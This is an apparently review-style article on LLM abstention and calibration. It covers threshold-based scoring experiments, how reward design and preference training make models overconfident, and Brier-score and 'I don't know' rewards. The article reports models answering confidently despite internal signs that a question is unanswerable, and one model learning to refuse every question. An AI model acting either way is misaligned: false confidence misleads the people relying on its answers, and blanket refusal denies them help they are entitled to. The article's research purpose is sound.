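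Overconfidence explains some of this. At a penalty of 10, the threshold for answering is 91%. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% on Humanity's Last Exam at the high penalties, so answering was consistent with its stated confidence on many questions. Overconfidence cannot explain the behaviour of GPT-5-mini, which stated an average confidence of 67% and made decisions that matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

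The prompt may also have discouraged abstaining. After giving the scoring rule, it asked the model for its best answer and its confidence, and both versions of the prompt made this request. Kalai and colleagues also stated the threshold, whereas Wang's models had to derive it from the penalty. A small trial with penalties by Kalai and colleagues suggests that this second difference matters less, at least for the strongest models.

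Studies with multiple-choice questions have found larger changes in behaviour. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models how many points they would get for a right answer, a wrong one and a refusal. At one extreme, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so if a refusal earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is at least 89% sure. At the other, a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, so a model should never refuse, because even a blind guess among four options gains 1.25 points on average. According to a summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, but they still didn't consistently make the choices that would have earned the most. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision by itself, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected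 score.

Kumaran and colleagues stated a confidence threshold directly and varied it. Their models could reply "5" to ask another model for help, which may be more attractive than admitting ignorance. Moon reports that GPT-4o asked for help on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. It should never have done so at that threshold, because the best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being correct. GPT-4o did abstain more at higher thresholds, as it should.

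The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, where a model should almost always abstain, only 13 of the 20 paraphrases produced abstention rates above 80%.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested eleven frontier models on mathematics, medical and science questions, with penalties of up to 100 points. Its design has an advantage over Wang's because the models were told they could say "I don't know" even when there was no penalty. Any change in abstention should therefore come from the penalty and the instruction to maximise the score, not from learning that abstaining was allowed. Moon lists the study among those in which stated stakes only partly changed abstention.

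*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and offered 4 points for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −0.5, −1 or −2 for a wrong one. Moon reports that an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. A model that recognises that every option is wrong should abstain at all three penalties, so this result is only weak evidence of a failure.

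### Separating the wording from the threshold

Moon tested whether a model that abstains more is following the threshold or reacting to the wording. The models were twelve versions of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. Each version answered 500 short factual questions under the rule Kalai and colleagues had used, at several thresholds. Moon then repeated the test with a line added to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives average abstention rates.

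| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Stating the rule made the models abstain more, but raising the threshold did not. With the original wording, abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. The extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold, and from 4% to 54% when no rule was stated.

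Average rates could hide compliance if few of the models' confidence values fell between the thresholds, so Moon looked at individual questions. A model whose confidence stays the same should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. With the original wording, models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst model did it on 40%. The experiment cannot rule out that the threshold itself changed the models' confidence, which would justify some of the reversals.

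Adding the reply line removed almost all the reversals, because the models then declined nearly every question at every threshold. That is consistent with a model that follows the rule but is badly underconfident, believing it is likely to be wrong on almost every question. At a threshold of 50%, the models answered 7% of the questions, whereas the best available estimate of their confidence justified answering 46%, and 71% of those answers were correct.

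Other rewordings moved the abstention rate in both directions. The rate was 24% when the prompt stated the rule for the 75% threshold as point penalties, 10% when it told the models to answer only if they were more than 75% sure and otherwise to abstain, and 55% when it gave no threshold and asked them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know. A benchmark that reports abstention under only one wording could be measuring the effect of that wording.

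Moon tested whether the models failed because they lacked a usable estimate of their own accuracy by giving them one. Each prompt contained the model's earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, and a threshold for deciding whether to give the answer or abstain. For example, a model should give an answer with a 70% chance of being correct if the threshold is 50%, but abstain if it is 90%. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly. The test was less conclusive for two of the four model families, which gave their own view of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18.

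Larger models did better on this test, which gave them the probability to compare with the threshold. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.46. But when it answered real questions without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstentions by only 3.4 points.

Moon's models are far smaller than the four in the *Nature* experiment, which probably explains part of the difference in results. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, Moon's four finished models also scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, but unlike the frontier models, none abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. Frontier models seem to respond to a stated threshold more than small open models do, but still too weakly to benefit from it when errors are heavily penalized.

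### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model reports its confidence but doesn't use it to decide whether to answer, a developer can use a program to withhold answers whose confidence is below the threshold. This guarantees that raising the threshold never produces more answers. Whether withholding answers improves the score depends on the quality of the confidence estimates.

Enforcing the threshold raised the scores of all ten of Wang's models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. The gains were 0.31 to 0.69 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, but every model still scored below zero. Their stated confidence was too high, so the program let too many wrong answers through. On the easier GPQA questions, averaged over all penalties, the gains were 0.02 to 0.16, and nine of the ten models scored above zero.

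Moon tried a different signal, the token probability each model gave to "true" when the program asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was correct. The program then corrected that probability using graded examples. At a threshold of 50%, this beat the prompt with the reply line for all twelve models. At 75%, the average difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The correction also depended on the questions used to fit it. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it did worse at 75% than always abstaining.

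Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, found a similar limit in eleven models, including GPT-5.5. Each model listed the facts it needed for a question and rated its confidence in them, and a program let it answer only if the average rating reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% lowered the share of questions answered only slightly, from 94.5% to 93.7%, because few ratings fell in that range. At 90%, the share dropped to 87.6%.

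At that setting, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 8.9%. Correct answers also fell, from 86.9% to about 78.6%, so the procedure lost roughly two correct answers for each error it prevented. It therefore raises the score only if the penalty for an error is more than about 2 points. It also takes three prompts for each question instead of one.

### When nobody states the rule

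Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so the scores from their experiment that matter for most conversations are those without a stated rule.

A company that builds a product on a model could state the rule on its users' behalf by putting a threshold in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Wang and colleagues put their penalties there, and the models did not adjust to them. The *Nature* experiment, which attached the rule to each question, is more encouraging, but it covered only short factual questions.

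Users can also ask for caution in ordinary words. Moon's request to say "I don't know" produced far more abstention than the original rule with its 75% threshold. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told three older OpenAI models to abstain when they lacked evidence. On 50 questions, most of them designed to be unanswerable or misleading, this cut GPT-4o's error rate from 30% to zero. GPT-4o also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered, but with so few questions, the rate of unnecessary abstention is very uncertain.

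*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about images, uses a prompt with much stronger language. It warns that the user will be fined and imprisoned if the model makes mistakes. Because the prompt also tells the model to answer only if it is very confident and supplies the words "I Don't Know", the threat may not be the cause of any rise in abstention. None of these requests specifies how much certainty is enough, so they can switch a model between bold and cautious behaviour but can't set how cautious it should be.

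Closed-rubric tests could measure whether a model can judge the stakes from the question alone, which open-rubric tests leave out. Kalai and colleagues suggest scoring closed questions by the harm an error would do, although they acknowledge that harms are hard to assess. They also note that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstained leaves no place for an answer such as "I would guess 1912", which may be the most useful response when a model is uncertain.

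Given the same bare questions, with no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini declined 63% and o4-mini declined 3%. The difference came from how their developer had built the models.

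## How ordinary post-training makes models overconfident

Neither of the usual training rewards encourages calibration. A correctness-only reward gives a model no credit for admitting uncertainty. A reward based on human preferences can be worse, because hedged answers tend to get lower ratings. Publishing more calibration tests doesn't change the rewards developers use, so calibration scores can stay low while developers rely on these two.

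### What a correctness-only reward encourages

A correctness-only reward scores answers the same way as binary grading. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average and an abstention earns 0, so the reward can encourage guessing, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so a model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.60 per question whether it states 60% or 100%.

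One common training algorithm draws several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error or abstention, and a model produces two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is 0.25, so the algorithm makes the correct answers more likely. It discourages abstentions exactly as much as errors, because both are 0.25 below the average. If none of the eight responses is correct, every reward equals the average and the question doesn't change the model. Training therefore discourages abstention on questions that the model sometimes gets right, and never encourages it on questions that the model always gets wrong.

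The reward also favours giving the same answer every time. Take a group of questions on which the model's first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. If the model gives its first choice with probability x, the two kinds of training favour different values of x:

- Correctness-only reward: 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x, which is highest at x = 1.
- Pretraining loss: −0.6 ln x − 0.4 ln(1 − x), which is lowest at x = 0.6.

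Pretraining favours probabilities that match the chance of being right, but a reward for correctness alone favours certainty. If a model learns to always give the same answer to a question, and that answer has a 60% chance of being right, a researcher who measured confidence by sampling many answers would find 100% confidence and 60% accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect training that maximises a reward to produce overconfidence.

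The reward ignores the percentage confidence that a model states, so the arithmetic can explain why training would leave an overconfident percentage uncorrected, but not why the percentage would rise.

### Abstention before and after training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how such training affects abstention. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but every problem in the standard training set had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward.

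After training, all four models refused much less often on three sets of unanswerable questions. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models refused at most 1% of the time after training. The training included no unanswerable problems, so the tendency to always answer had carried over to questions unlike those in training.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. For example, one question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were fine-tuned from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises.

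The developers of those two models had fine-tuned them on worked solutions from other models, not directly on a correctness reward. The Tülu 3 models provide a cleaner test because the Allen Institute for AI released a version after each stage of post-training. The first two stages, which used example responses and then human-style preferences, mostly increased abstention on unanswerable questions. The third stage, which used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that could be checked as correct, reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions.

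After all of post-training, the smaller Tülu model still abstained more often than its base model in most situations. The main exception was questions that lacked necessary context, such as the dog's weight. Abstention on these fell sharply in the first stage, possibly because the example conversations included few of them.

Longer reasoning did not restore the models' rate of abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one of the reasoning models write up to 4,096 tokens before answering, instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of mathematics questions and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

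Wu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted how many factual questions models left unanswered. They also compared accuracy and calibration on the questions that every model in a group had attempted.

| Model | Reasoning training | Not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
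| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitation | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | Reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | Reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

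The number of questions differs between families, so the counts are comparable only within each family. In both Qwen families, the reasoning models attempted almost every question, but they were no more accurate than the original model on the shared questions and were worse calibrated. Training by imitation reduced caution about as much as reinforcement learning did. A correctness reward may still have contributed indirectly, because the R1-Distill models imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with such a reward. But dropping reinforcement learning while keeping imitation would probably leave most of the overconfidence in place.

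The DeepSeek pair is the strongest counterexample. R1 attempted far more questions than V3 and was more accurate and better calibrated. Its calibration error was 18 points lower while its accuracy was only 7 points higher, so greater accuracy can't explain the whole improvement. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, R1's average stated confidence was about 66%, compared with 77% for V3. The comparison shows that a model can undergo extensive training with a correctness reward and still be better calibrated than a comparable model without it, but it doesn't show that the reward caused the improvement, because the rest of the models' post-training also differs.

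### Stated confidence before and after training

Damani and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model before and after correctness-only training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They asked both versions for answers and confidence percentages on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Questions | Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
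|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Trained | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Base | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Six other sets | Trained | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Calibration improved on the task used for training and worsened elsewhere. If a model states 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error and Brier score both equal its error rate, and its AUROC is 0.50. The trained model's error rates, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other sets, exactly match its calibration errors and Brier scores in the table. It must therefore have stated almost complete confidence in nearly every answer, which explains both results.

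If the base model was overconfident throughout, the same reasoning puts its average stated confidence at about 93%, so training raised it by about 7 points. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 23 points, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but accuracy on the other questions barely changed, so the gap there widened. Similarly, mathematics training reduced calibration error on mathematics questions from 0.39 to 0.26, while the Brier score on other subjects worsened from 0.46 to 0.49.

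Most of the overconfidence in the stated percentages was there before reinforcement learning began, even though base models' probabilities tend to be well calibrated. Training with the correctness reward made the percentages somewhat more extreme. This was a side effect, since Damani and colleagues did not ask for percentages during this training. The larger problem was that the reward did not correct the existing overconfidence.

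This pattern also makes a developer's own tests misleading. Someone who measured calibration only on HotpotQA would conclude that the training had helped.

### Human preference and hedged answers

Developers who train on human preferences often first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then use its scores as the reward. If the reward model gives b extra points to a response without hedges, removing the hedges raises the reward by b whether the answer is right or wrong. Unlike a reward that depends only on correctness, this one pushes the model towards sounding sure.

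*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this effect in one reward model by comparing plain statements with statements containing strengtheners (expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain") or weakeners (hedges such as "I think").

| Wording | Average reward score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 0.82 |
| Weakener | −1.86 |

Hedging cost 5.89 points compared with a plain statement, and emphasising certainty cost 3.21. The reward model therefore favoured unqualified assertion over emphatic confidence.

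The study found something similar in human ratings. It counted strengtheners and weakeners in the responses people had chosen and rejected. People tended to reject responses with weakeners but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, did not favour strengtheners. This comparison can't separate wording from quality, because a hedged response may also be vaguer or more often wrong. The evidence therefore supports only a bias against hedges, not the common claim that people prefer confident answers.

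*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of confidence. Its comparisons include the same response with high and low confidence scores attached, so any difference in reward must come from the score. All the reward models in the study favoured high confidence, some much more than others. This is good evidence of a bias in reward models, but it doesn't show whether they learned the bias from human choices or exaggerated it.

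Both studies also found the expected overconfidence in models trained on preferences. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, these models used more strengtheners than weakeners, while base models and models trained only to follow instructions did the reverse. The reward scores alone would not predict this many strengtheners, since plain statements scored higher than statements with strengtheners. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, models trained on human preferences stated too much confidence on all five question sets, which covered counting, school mathematics, professional knowledge, science and common misconceptions.

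Preference training can distort a model's probabilities as well as its wording. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and a version that then went through direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The final version was much worse calibrated than the first two by their sampling measure.

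Their theory predicts that preference optimisation is more likely to harm calibration than fine-tuning on examples. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining, which favours calibrated probabilities. Preference optimisation uses a different loss that doesn't favour them, so calibration can get worse, though it doesn't have to.

Preference training does not always make a model less willing to abstain. In Tülu, it mostly increased abstention, although the same general method harmed calibration in the Mistral model. These findings are compatible because the Tülu result concerns how often a model declines unanswerable questions, while the Mistral result concerns how concentrated its answers are. The example conversations and preferences that developers choose probably matter as much as the method.

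### From GPT-4 to later models

The best-known report of post-training reducing calibration is OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, *GPT-4*. OpenAI described the base model as "highly calibrated" and wrote that its post-training process reduced this calibration. It included calibration plots for the model before and after post-training.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training had apparently changed how the model's confidence related to its answers without changing its knowledge.

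Calibration can also differ greatly between generations of models. On questions from American medical licensing exams, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. This comparison covers only one confidence level and one kind of question, but it suggests that a developer can improve calibration between generations even if post-training makes it somewhat worse.

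Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the GPT-4 pattern holds more widely. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones, but post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues also found clear exceptions. Post-trained models that reasoned before answering school mathematics problems were underconfident. The most common of a model's 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but many of the other samples disagreed with it. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident too. The researchers explain that a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it, so pretraining can't easily adjust how confident that answer will be. Adding reasoning can therefore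 worsen calibration even without reinforcement learning.

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that calibration improved more often than it declined when developers fine-tuned models that answer questions about images. These models learned from example conversations instead of a reward, so the result fits Nakkiran's theory. It counts against the broader claim that all post-training harms calibration.

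Some recent post-training has also produced models, such as GPT-5-mini, that abstain much more. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about that model's training to show which change was responsible.

### Missing knowledge or learned behaviour

An overconfident model may lack internal information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, or it may have that information but have learned to answer confidently anyway. If the second explanation is right, a little more training should make it express uncertainty again.

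Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary training. The two instruction-tuned models often reached their full refusal rate within 50 training steps. This speed suggests that the models could still refuse unanswerable problems but ordinary training had suppressed the ability, or that they could easily learn to do so.

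Accuracy usually fell only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on one set of competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems after the same training. It refused often only when 30% of the problems in its training set were unanswerable.

The models also refused factual questions more often, although all the new training problems were mathematical. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on factual questions rose from 9% to 99%. But every question in the factual test was unanswerable, and all the tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that had started refusing every factual question would have scored just as well.

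The experiment also addresses only part of the problem, because the models still received no reward for abstaining when a question had an answer they didn't know. They learned to spot defective questions, which is different from recognising the limits of their own knowledge.

Other evidence suggests that models often detect that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed doubt while working through unanswerable questions and then gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

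In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They looked at the scores each model gave to possible first tokens, and compared the highest score for a token that would begin an answer with the highest score for one that would begin an abstention. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

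It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in the most cautious model to 41% in the least cautious. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to typically about 5% of each model's components. Those in earlier layers made answering more likely, and those in later layers made it less likely, but often by too little to change the outcome. A small classifier using the activity of these components improved the decision to answer or abstain by 12.2 percentage points.

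Their conclusion that hallucination is a failure of control, not knowledge, is stronger than their results support. With an AUROC of 0.81, the classifier would misorder about one in five pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, so no cut-off could sort all the questions correctly. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, which the models didn't have when they answered. Because the study tested no base models, it can't show that post-training caused the failure.

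Damani's results allow a rough estimate of how much each explanation contributes. After correctness-only training, the model answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.37. If it had stated 63% confidence in every answer, its score would have been 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23. The best separate classifiers, which Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether each answer was right, reached 0.22. About nine-tenths of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.22 would therefore come from lowering the general level of confidence, and about a tenth from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

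This estimate covers one model and one kind of question. It suggests that most of the harm from overconfidence came from stated confidence that was too high overall, which ordinary training had not corrected, and that the model had only a limited ability to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. On the six unfamiliar question sets, the better of the two classifiers scored 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating the average accuracy of 54% every time.

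## Training rewards that pay for calibration

A reward based only on correctness is unaffected by a model's stated confidence, so an obvious fix is to make the reward depend on it. Some researchers score the percentage confidence a model attaches to each answer, while others give the model some reward for replying "I don't know". In models with up to 8 billion parameters, scoring the percentage has cut calibration error sharply, usually with little loss of accuracy. Rewarding abstention has proved harder to control, and at least one model learned to decline every question.

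### Adding a Brier score to the correctness reward

Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score of each answer from the usual correctness reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the formula is:

Reward = y − (q − y)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
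| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this reward is highest when q equals p, because the second term is then zero. The remaining p² grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get the best possible reward by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. A model that accurately states its probability p of being correct receives −p(1 − p) on average, which is zero whether the answer is certain to be wrong or certain to be right.

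For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The prompt asked the model to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence as a number. As a baseline, they trained the same model with the correctness reward alone.

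| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration on HotpotQA became almost perfect, while accuracy fell by about one point. As with the classifiers described earlier, most of the fall in the Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21, came from lower confidence overall. The model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.69.

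The six other question sets covered trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. AUROC rose on these too, from 0.50 to 0.68, so part of what the model learned carried over to new tasks. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and add that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

A repeat of the experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 under the Brier reward and 0.26 under the correctness reward, with almost the same accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%). On five other question sets, the Brier reward's calibration error was 0.25, down from 0.45 in the base model. A separate classifier, which predicts whether the correctness-trained model's answers are right, matched the Brier reward's calibration error on mathematics and had a better AUROC (0.78 against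 0.67). However, the classifier was less well calibrated on other subjects, and it requires running a second large model.

These gains came mostly from the reward, not from the prompt's request to analyse uncertainty. Damani and colleagues gave the same request to the correctness-trained model, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the Brier-trained model still had a calibration error of only 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

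### From an open-rubric test to the Brier reward

Kalai and colleagues designed their open-rubric scoring for tests, while the Brier reward comes from the theory of forecasting. Averaging the first over all possible thresholds gives the second, up to a change of scale:

1. A question gives 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. A model should answer when its chance of being right is above t.
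2. Suppose a model states a confidence q, and a program lets it answer whenever q is above t. At thresholds from 0 to q, the model answers and earns y. At thresholds from q to 1, it abstains and earns t.
3. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average score is qy + (1 − q²)/2. The first part comes from answering and the second from abstaining.
4. Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the Brier reward y − (q − y)² simplifies to 2qy − q².
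5. The average score is therefore ½ + ½[y − (q − y)²].

If a model states 80% confidence and is right, it earns 1 point at four-fifths of the thresholds and an average of 0.9 for abstaining at the rest, for an overall average of 0.80 + 0.18 = 0.98. The formula gives the same result, ½ + ½(1 − 0.04) = 0.98. If the model is wrong, it earns only the 0.18 from abstaining, which also matches the formula, ½ + ½(0 − 0.64) = 0.18.

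If a model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% confidence earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.66, while stating 60% earns 0.68. Training on the Brier reward therefore means training on an open-rubric test at every threshold.

A real test has only a few thresholds, so it measures confidence less precisely. Kalai and colleagues used 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. At all four, a stated confidence of 55% leads to the same decision as one of 70%, so the test can't distinguish them. Training on that test would move a model's confidence into the right range, but not to the right number within it.

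The derivation also relies on a program to compare the stated confidence with the threshold. The Brier reward trains the model to state a calibrated percentage but does not train it to abstain. Unless its developer adds the program, a model trained this way could still answer every question on a closed-rubric test and score no better than before.

### Training with the threshold in the prompt

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), based mainly at ByteDance, first tried a more direct method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They borrowed the wording that Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random, stated it in the prompt, and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. If this had worked, one model could have adjusted its caution to any threshold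 a user named.

It failed in preliminary experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the model abstained about equally often at every threshold. It also declined too many questions when wrong answers carried no penalty, and its ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as the threshold rose.

Wu and colleagues blame the noise from sampling thresholds. A more specific explanation, which they did not test, is that the algorithm compares responses to the same question. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score higher at any threshold above zero. In a group with only right answers and abstentions, the right answers score higher at any threshold below 100%. A group must therefore contain all three kinds of response for the threshold to affect whether training encourages abstention.

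In their second method, the model states its confidence as a percentage, and they apply the threshold afterwards. They averaged the score over all thresholds, as in the derivation above, which gave the same reward as Damani and colleagues used. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared it with a version trained for correctness alone. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version that needs no bins.

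| Training reward | BeyondAIME accuracy | BeyondAIME calibration error | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.1% | 0.63 | 46.6% | 0.45 |
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 60.8% | 0.30 |
| Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 62.1% | 0.08 |

BeyondAIME has only 100 problems, so the small gain in accuracy may be chance, but the drop in calibration error is far too large to be chance. The trained model's AUROC on these problems was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5, which had no extra training for this task. GPT-5 still solved far more of the problems (68%).

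Wu and colleagues then tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA without further training. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, which is good evidence that some of the skill transferred to factual questions. They also report that its calibration error was similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge.

The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The model answered 5.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.46, so its average confidence was probably about 52%. The original model's average confidence was about 88%, so training had removed much of the overconfidence, but the model was still very overconfident. A model that stated 0% confidence in every answer would have had a calibration error of only 0.06.

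They also tried reading confidence from the critic, a second network that some training algorithms use to predict the reward. This gave the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, at 0.06, but an error of 0.67 on SimpleQA. The critic's confidence on SimpleQA was far too high overall, though it still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the stated percentages did, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.70. Good calibration on the training subject may therefore not carry over to another subject, even when confidence still helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

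### Paying for "I don't know"

A three-level reward lets a model abstain and scores abstention between a wrong answer and a right one. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount r for "I don't know". If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than abstaining earns when p is above (1 + r)/2.

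They trained two small models on about 8,000 four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
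| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

The reward controls how often the models abstain, but only coarsely. For Granite, raising it by 0.25 points increased abstention from 7% to 78%, and raising it by a further 0.3 points made the model abstain on every question. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast quoted by IBM Think that a model that says "I don't know" to everything "is not very useful either".

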